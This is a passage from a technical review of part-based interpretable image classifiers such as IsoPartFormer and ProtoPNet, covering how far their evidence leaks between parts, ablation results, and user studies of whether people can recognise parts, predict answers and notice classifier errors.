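The "isolated" column is the hardest to interpret, though it looks like the strongest evidence of leakage. A network trained on whole photographs has never had to identify a bird from a lone wing, so it would probably lose some accuracy even without leakage. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell to 57.5% when Tomczyk and colleagues divided its patches into five compact chunks unrelated to its prototypes, and to 59.1% when they made five groups from its own regions. They warn against reading the size of the drop as the share of the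 decision that leaks. The drop doesn't come from the procedure for deleting patches, because ProtoPNet and ProtoViT keep their normal accuracy when the whole photograph goes through as a single region.

The retrained figures are a fairer test of what each design needs. After retraining, PDiscoFormer was only 3.7 points below its original accuracy, so its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the bird without the rest of the photograph. ProtoPNet remained 29 points below and ProtoViT 67. ProtoViT did poorly partly because its regions are tiny and together cover only 16% of the photograph. It reached 44.8% when retrained with IsoPartFormer's larger parts as its regions, still far below its original 82.5%. The backbones also differ, since CaiT-XXS is a much smaller transformer than ViT-B.

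Retraining can also hide some of the accuracy lost to isolation. PDiscoFormer normally keeps most of its backbone frozen, so the retrained version has an advantage over the original. On FGVC-Aircraft, which has photographs of 100 kinds of aircraft, its accuracy rose from 50.6% as trained to 84.7% after retraining under isolation. Isolation removes information, so the gain must come from the extra training. PDiscoFormer lost little accuracy on birds, but it lost 10 points on Stanford Dogs and 15 on PartImageNet.

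In the audit, Zhu and colleagues' method with ViT-g, a transformer about 13 times the size of ViT-B, reached only 14.1% on CUB after retraining. Yet the patches that this version treats as background, encoded without the rest of the image, were enough to classify 90% of a sample of 300 photographs. Unless the scenery gives away the species, some of these patches must show the bird, and the method has separated bird from background badly. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude instead that the larger backbone stores its evidence about the bird in background patches, but a patch encoded without the bird can't contain information from the bird's pixels.

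### Painting over one part at a time

The audit also measures leakage by changing pixels. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a classifier reports for region $n$ of a photograph. Painting over all the other explained regions changes it to $a_n$, and painting over only region $n$ changes it to $b_n$. If $T = \sum_n |e_n|$ is the total size of the original evidence, the two measures are

$$\text{conflation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_n |a_n - e_n| \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_n |b_n|$$

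Conflation is the change in a part's evidence when the other parts are removed, and retained evidence is the evidence for a part that remains when the part itself is removed. Here is an invented example with two parts.

| Photograph | Evidence for the head | Evidence for the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Tail painted over | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Head painted over | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Painting over the tail changes the head's evidence by 0.9, and painting over the head changes the tail's by 0.3. Conflation is therefore 1.2 out of 4.0, or 30%. The head keeps 2.4 points without its own pixels and the tail keeps 0.8, so retained evidence is 3.2 out of 4.0, or 80%. A user would believe the head contributed 3 points, though most of them don't depend on the head's pixels.

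Tomczyk and colleagues computed both measures on 200 CUB test photographs. In this table, they painted over regions with the photograph's average colour.

| System | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% |

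Low conflation can be misleading on its own. ProtoViT's evidence hardly changes when its other regions are removed, but those regions are so small that most of the bird is still visible. Its retained evidence reveals the leakage. SOP's conflation is low partly because its 20 groups are nearly identical, with an average overlap of 0.97, so painting over the others removes almost nothing outside the group being tested.

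Painting over pixels also creates an unnatural picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes, and that deleting a transformer's patches causes much less of this distortion. The choice of paint also affects the scores. When Tomczyk and colleagues blurred the regions instead, PDiscoFormer's conflation fell from 42.8% to 21.0% and its retained evidence rose to 108.4%. But PDiscoFormer and the three prototype systems in the table kept at least 62% of their evidence with every kind of paint, so the broad finding doesn't depend on that choice.

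### Finding parts that can stand alone

IsoPartFormer needs parts that are informative without their surroundings. It finds them with class labels but without part labels or boxes.

The system first separates the object from the background by clustering DINOv2 features, as Amir and colleagues did with DINO. It then crops the photograph to the object. On CUB, the resulting masks include 96% of the bird's pixels on average, along with a margin of background. They fail badly on about 1% of the photographs, often because a hummingbird is touching a feeder or a flower.

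Next, the system divides the object into six coarse parts and each coarse part into smaller ones, 16 in all. As in PDiscoNet, each patch has a share in every coarse part, based on distance. The sub-parts then divide their parent's share. If a patch belongs 80% to the head, and the crown gets three-quarters of that share, the patch belongs 60% to the crown. A sub-part competes only with others of the same parent, so the crown can't take patches from the tail.

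To train the parts, the system repeatedly draws a few photographs from each of 15 classes. It uses some of them to build an example of each class from coarse parts and sub-parts, then classifies the others by how well their parts match those of each example. Most of the penalties resemble PDiscoFormer's, and another stops a single sub-part from taking over its parent. After training, the system assigns each patch on the object entirely to its strongest coarse part.

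Dividing the parts into sub-parts improves the match with CUB's marked body points, but only at the finer level. The 16 sub-parts have an NMI of 68.6 and an ARI of 51.0, compared with 60.4 and 35.0 for 16 parts found directly. The classifier and its explanations use the six coarse parts, which score 56.8 and 29.2, slightly worse than the 60.0 and 31.5 for six parts found without sub-parts. The coarse parts do stay in place from one photograph to the next, with the highest consistency score in the comparison, 67.8% against 49.2% for PDiscoFormer.

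### From separate parts to one score

The main version of IsoPartFormer uses DINOv2's ViT-g, which has 40 layers. As in the two-stage model from *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, each part's patches go through the network separately, with their own summary and register tokens. The system shifts the position codes so that every part appears at the centre of the grid. It then averages the patches' output vectors to get the part vector.

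Some species are easier to recognise from two parts together, so IsoPartFormer adds pair terms. It takes the vectors of two parts after layer 36, puts them side by side and passes them through the last four layers together. The result depends only on those two parts. Six parts make at most 15 pairs.

Every class has a learned prototype for each part and for each pair. The contributions of part $k$ and of the pair $u,v$ to the score of class $c$ are

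$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) \qquad z_c^{(uv)} = \frac{s'}{|E|}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

where $f$ is the vector of a part or pair, $P$ and $Q$ are the prototypes, $w_k$ is the share of the object that the part covers, $|E|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. The class score is the sum of all these terms. A perfect match contributes zero and anything less subtracts points, so the class with the smallest total loss wins.

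Suppose a decision has two parts. The head covers 30% of the bird and the body 70%, with $s = 20$ and $s' = 10$.

| Term | Cosine with Savannah sparrow | Points | Cosine with song sparrow | Points | Lead for Savannah sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | −0.6 | 0.70 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| Body | 0.80 | −2.8 | 0.85 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Head and body together | 0.85 | −1.5 | 0.80 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
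| Sum | | −4.9 | | −5.9 | 1.0 |

The last column is the useful one for a reader. IsoPartFormer's own explanations show a similar lead, measured over the average of the three next-best classes, and place each part beside the same part of training birds. Each part is weighted by its area, so a small part counts for less than a large one that matches equally well. This seems poorly suited to birds, where a mark near the eye can identify the species, although the pair terms don't depend on area and may partly compensate.

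Training penalises wrong answers from both the full sum and each term alone. This forces the model to use the tail to help identify the species even when the head would have been enough.

### What isolation costs

Tomczyk and colleagues trained the same model with and without isolation, which shows more clearly than a comparison of different systems how much isolation reduces performance. All the systems in this table use ViT-g except the one marked ViT-B.

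| System | CUB | FGVC-Aircraft | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on the same crop | 92.1% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| IsoPartFormer without isolation | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| IsoPartFormer | 91.9% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| IsoPartFormer with ViT-B | 90.7% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| SOP, retrained under isolation | 91.9% | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| PDiscoFormer, retrained under isolation | 87.7% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

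Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on birds, 1.7 on cars and 3.1 on aircraft. SOP matched IsoPartFormer on birds, so isolated regions can support high accuracy in more than one design. However, SOP's groups are nearly identical, so they don't explain separate parts of the bird.

Some of IsoPartFormer's main results depend on its larger backbone. Across 11 datasets, it averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for Zhu and colleagues' method with its leakage and a ViT-B. With a ViT-B of its own, IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0%. This smaller version still uses a ViT-g to find the parts, so classifying one photograph takes about 33 times as much computation as an ordinary ViT-B classifier. The main version takes 3.5 times as much as an ordinary ViT-g classifier.

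The next table shows the effect of adding the main components one at a time, using CUB and ViT-g. The last column gives the rank correlation between the parts' claimed contributions and the actual effects of painting over them. It is 1 if the two rankings agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Version | Accuracy | Conflation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, no isolation | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
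| With isolation | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| With sub-parts | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| With pair terms | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| With the last four layers trained in isolation | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| The full model trained without isolation | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |

Isolation alone accounts for most of the gain in the last column. Training the last layers without isolation produced the most accurate but least faithful version, with more than twice the conflation of the frozen backbone. Ordinary training therefore seems to increase leakage because leakage helps the model classify.

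The pair terms work more simply than their design suggests. Tomczyk and colleagues trained a version in which the two parts of a pair couldn't exchange information in the last layers, and accuracy on CUB stayed at 91.8% in matched runs. The gain must therefore come from comparing the combined appearance of two parts with a prototype for that combination. The network doesn't need to model any further relation between the parts, so skipping the second pass could save compute.

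Using six parts is a compromise between accuracy and having parts with ordinary names. With three parts, IsoPartFormer reached 92.5% on CUB, but a user would see regions like "front" and "back". With eight, accuracy was 91.4% and NMI rose from 56.8 to 68.9. Anyone who wants parts with ordinary names might reasonably accept losing half a point of accuracy.

### Does removing a part have the claimed effect?

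Tomczyk and colleagues compared how each system's explanations ranked parts with the effect of removing those parts. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer, 0.23 for Zhu and colleagues' method, 0.17 for ProtoPNet, 0.11 for ProtoViT and 0.04 for SOP.

The gap is large, but the way IsoPartFormer computes its score nearly guarantees a correlation of about 0.94. The test deletes a part's patches from the model's input and keeps the other parts where they were. The other parts' vectors can't change, so the effect of the deletion follows almost directly from the terms in the explanation. The correlation is below 1 mainly because the explanation gives each part half the credit for its pairs, whereas deleting the part removes those pairs entirely. Painting over the part is a harder test because the network still has to encode the paint. That test gave the 0.90 in the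 table above.

Tomczyk and colleagues also swapped parts between birds by exchanging patches inside the model. When they gave a Brewer's blackbird the wing of a red-winged blackbird, the model's prediction changed to red-winged blackbird. Across CUB, a swapped part matched the donor's species best in 67% of cases and the original species in 0.3%, while the evidence for the other parts hardly changed. Without isolation, the swapped part usually still matched the original species best, because its new vector included information from the rest of the original bird.

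All these tests keep the part boundaries fixed. As in the two-stage model, the boundaries depend on the whole photograph, so their shape could leak information. To check, Tomczyk and colleagues filled every part with a plain colour, keeping only the outlines. With isolated parts, the model then identified 0.7% of the birds, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing, whereas the version without isolation identified 37.5%. The outlines seem to contain almost no information about the species.

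IsoPartFormer takes the evidence for each part only from the pixels inside that part's boundary, but a change elsewhere in the photograph can still move the boundary. When the system searched for the parts again after each part was painted over, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. (This test counts only the parts' own terms, so its starting value differs slightly.) Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced the background with one from a different photograph. No answers changed with the boundaries fixed, but 21.5% changed when the system searched again, slightly more than the 18.5% without isolation.

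### What the sum leaves out

Cropping to the object also removes context that could be legitimate evidence. A ship is usually on water, and Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that losing such context may be one reason IsoPartFormer scores 98.6% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, while the best leaky classifier scores 99.7%. For cars, the mask sometimes leaves out the dark wheels, so the crop cuts them off. The explanation remains faithful to the pixels the classifier received, but a user may not notice that those pixels didn't include the wheels.

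An exact sum also can't show which property of a part mattered. In one published example, IsoPartFormer misclassifies a common tern as an elegant tern, and the body provides more than half of the evidence. The body was encoded alone, so this evidence can't have come from the beak, but a birder still can't tell whether it came from the colour of the feathers, the shape of the body or the strip of background that the mask left around it.

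## Whether people can use part explanations

IsoPartFormer's explanation of the misclassified tern shows which parts the classifier relied on, but a person could still fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Studies with people measure three abilities that are easy to confuse. Recognising a part means, for example, seeing that a set of highlighted patches all show tails and finding the tail in a new photograph. Predicting the classifier's answer means working out from the explanation which species it chose. Noticing errors means telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

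People can recognise the parts of some systems fairly well, and they can predict the answer if the display includes the model's scores. So far there is little evidence that part explanations help them notice errors.

### Recognising a part

To test DisParQ, Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 native English speakers online and showed them concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM without saying which system each came from. Each concept appeared as the image patches that activate it most. In 21 questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In another 21, they saw a new photograph with four marked regions and chose which region matched the concept, or "none of the above". Guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

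| System | All questions | CUB | Stanford Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

All three systems did far better than chance. DisParQ's lead is statistically significant everywhere except over PIP-Net on birds.

Asking people whether a concept looks consistent is a poor substitute for testing whether they can locate it, because the two measures gave different results. On birds, participants rated DisParQ's concepts as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's but located both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they gave all three systems similarly low ratings but located DisParQ's concepts correctly 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's.

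The test counts an answer as correct if it matches where the model located the concept. Participants don't have to name the concept or judge whether it mattered for the class.

*Tell me why* describes a user study of 77 prototypes, with 50 random examples of each. On average, 86% of a prototype's examples fell into a single category, such as "breast" or "beak". One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures, which the paper calls a possible bias in the dataset.

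With ProtoPNet, a user has to recognise the same part twice, in the training patch and in the region the model matched to it. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested these steps separately with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used six prototype systems, trained on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They report the number of comparisons but not the number of workers.

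In 1,304 comparisons, workers saw two prototypes from different systems and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. In another 1,984, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched, and chose the one whose prototype and region showed the same thing. They could also answer "both" or "none", so a worker clicking at random would accept half the prototypes and half the matches.

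| System | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

Workers accepted 52% and 60% of the prototypes from the other two systems, both variants of ProtoPNet, but only 35% to 37% of their matches. So people often found a prototype meaningful by itself but rejected most claims that "this looks like that". The workers saw the most important prototypes for each photograph, so unimportant matches can't explain the low acceptance rates.

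The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. ACE has no matches to show, so Davoodi and colleagues showed workers two patches from the same concept. The workers accepted only 31% of these pairs as similar, whereas people in the original test of ACE almost always spotted the odd image out. The two studies used different images and concepts, but spotting an outlier is probably also much easier than judging whether two patches show the same thing.

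*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by a different method. It ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

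Davoodi and colleagues object that people interpret rating scales differently, and that the rectangles in these displays often cover more than the region that activated the prototype. They instead asked workers to make simple choices and outlined only the most active area. Workers still rejected most of the matches, so rating scales and rectangles can't fully explain why people reject them.

### Predicting the model's answer

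Davoodi and colleagues also asked workers to guess which class the model had chosen. Each display showed the ten most active prototypes, the regions they matched, and the relative strength of each match. A number beside each prototype identified its class. Over 607 explanations, workers guessed correctly 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool. The chance level depended on how many classes appeared in each display.

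These high scores show that people can follow a sum of evidence when they see the amounts and the classes, but not that they understood the parts. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 12 beside them, a worker can answer "12" without looking at the bird. Even following the evidence is difficult with ProtoPool, because each of its prototypes counts towards several classes, and the display listed three for each.

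The test also excluded every photograph for which using the ten prototypes alone would have changed the model's prediction. On CUB, ProtoPool's prediction stays the same in only 12% of cases when it uses its top ten prototypes, and in 39% when it uses 100 of its 202. Even a reader who understood all ten prototypes would usually have too little information to predict the full model's output.

People did much worse with ProtoPNet when they had to rely on the pictures. In the main task of HIVE, participants saw explanations for four species that a photographed bird might be, without the species names, and picked the one they thought was correct. With ProtoPNet they were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The correct species was also the model's answer for every photograph. The display showed the matches but not their scores, which probably accounts for much of the difference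 from 96.0%.

ProtoTree did worse still, at 33.8%. Kim and colleagues had found that the full tree overwhelmed participants, so they showed the model's path up to the last two decisions and let people make those themselves. For each decision, participants judged whether a prototype was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four species. They understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly, so the hard part seems to have been judging the prototypes.

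Heatmaps without parts were not clearly worse than part explanations. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants picked the right species 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, a widely used post-hoc heatmap method, and 45.6% of the time with BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. BagNet always chooses the class with the strongest heatmap, so its answer should be easy to predict. But when participants were asked to predict it, they succeeded only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. BagNet's heatmaps show exactly the evidence it adds up, but this doesn't help people much if the maps for four species look alike.

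Tomczyk and colleagues used the same task to compare IsoPartFormer with three other systems in a pilot study of 33 people. Each person saw three photographs per system, giving 99 answers per system. Participants again tried to pick the true species out of four, so the chance level was 25%. Tomczyk and colleagues then counted how often the choice matched the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right, which they call simulatability.

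| System | True species chosen | Model's answer chosen (simulatability) |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

IsoPartFormer came first in both columns, while PDiscoFormer's explanations were no better than guessing for finding the true species. On that task, only IsoPartFormer's lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.81) and ProtoViT (p = 0.65) could easily be due to chance. Tomczyk and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction for these three would raise 0.02 to 0.06. They report no significance tests for simulatability.

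The pilot also can't show whether faithful evidence helped people, because the displays differed in other ways. IsoPartFormer's display put the photograph next to a bird from the training set, with matching parts in matching colours and a percentage for each part. PDiscoFormer's display had a part map and a heatmap of the evidence, but no comparison bird. ProtoViT's evidence leaks heavily, but its display also included a comparison image, and participants did almost as well with ProtoViT as with IsoPartFormer.

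### Noticing errors

HIVE and the pilot also included a more direct test, called the agreement task. Participants saw one photograph with one explanation, without the name of the predicted species, and judged whether the model was right. A useful explanation would lead them to accept many correct predictions and few wrong ones. Participants who were guessing would accept both equally often.

| Study | System | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
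|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| | ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |
| | BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| | Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | IsoPartFormer | 66% | 59% |
| | ProtoViT | 65% | 56% |
| | PDiscoFormer | 78% | 76% |
| | Grad-CAM | 72% | 43% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong answers with every system except Grad-CAM in the pilot. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. Among the part-based systems, ProtoPNet has the widest gap between the columns, at about 20 points. When people saw PDiscoFormer's explanations, they thought almost any answer looked right.

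IsoPartFormer did no better here than the systems whose evidence leaks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, was 53.4% (95% interval 44% to 63%), so it may not differ from chance, which is 50%. Grad-CAM reached 64.6% (56% to 73%). But participants in HIVE could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones with Grad-CAM, so its lead in the pilot may not persist in a larger study.

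The results of the four-species task support the same conclusion. When the model had misclassified a photograph, HIVE's participants identified the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues didn't run this version with ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. In the pilot, success rates on misclassified photographs were between 20% and 32% for all four systems.

The pilot's percentages also show what people chose when the model was wrong. IsoPartFormer was wrong in 50 of its 99 trials, and in those participants chose its wrong answer 23 times and the true species 15 times. In the 50 Grad-CAM trials with a wrong prediction, the counts were 14 and 16. These numbers are small, but they show why an explanation that helps people predict the model's answer can make its errors harder to notice. An explanation that makes the evidence for "elegant tern" clear may also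 persuade the reader that the bird is an elegant tern.

People like explanations even if they don't help with this. At the end of each HIVE study, participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They also rated their own understanding of the explanations as fair to good, and lowered those ratings after seeing how well they had done.

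Most of these participants were not birders, and the studies hid the species names so that people would rely on the explanations alone. An expert who knows that a Savannah sparrow has a short tail could check an explanation against that knowledge, so the results may understate how much part explanations help experts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a better test would use bird experts and a realistic task.

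Automatic scores may not be able to replace such tests. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a heatmap covered the object and how much participants trusted the prediction. NMI and ARI also measure position, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people can use the parts.

### When people can check a property

None of these studies compared people who had an explanation with people who had only the model's answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for concept bottleneck models, in two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 342 people classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model misclassified two of the photographs. Each of its six concepts combined a part with a property, such as "striped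 chest" or "white throat".

One study randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first worked alone, the second saw the model's answer, and the third saw the answer and the concepts. The fourth could also switch concepts on or off and watch the answer change. The other study used the same four groups with 363 people, who classified emails as real or fraudulent.

In the email study, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing its concepts raised it to 83%, whether or not people could change them. The differences between the three groups with a model were not statistically significant overall. But on the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). This is modest evidence that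 concepts can help people notice the model's errors, though it comes from text rather than images.

Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that showing people concepts helps them more than showing the model's answer alone only if they find the task hard, can easily identify the concepts and change some of them. The sparrow task fits these conditions better than the email task, because a striped chest is easier to verify than a tone of urgency. People who choose to change concepts may also be more careful, so some of the benefit may come from that care rather than from changing the concepts.

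A non-expert can check a concept such as "striped chest" against the photograph, but would need to know what a song sparrow's chest should look like to check part evidence such as "chest, 0.9 points for song sparrow". Attributes linked to parts would let non-experts make this check, though leakage can affect them too.
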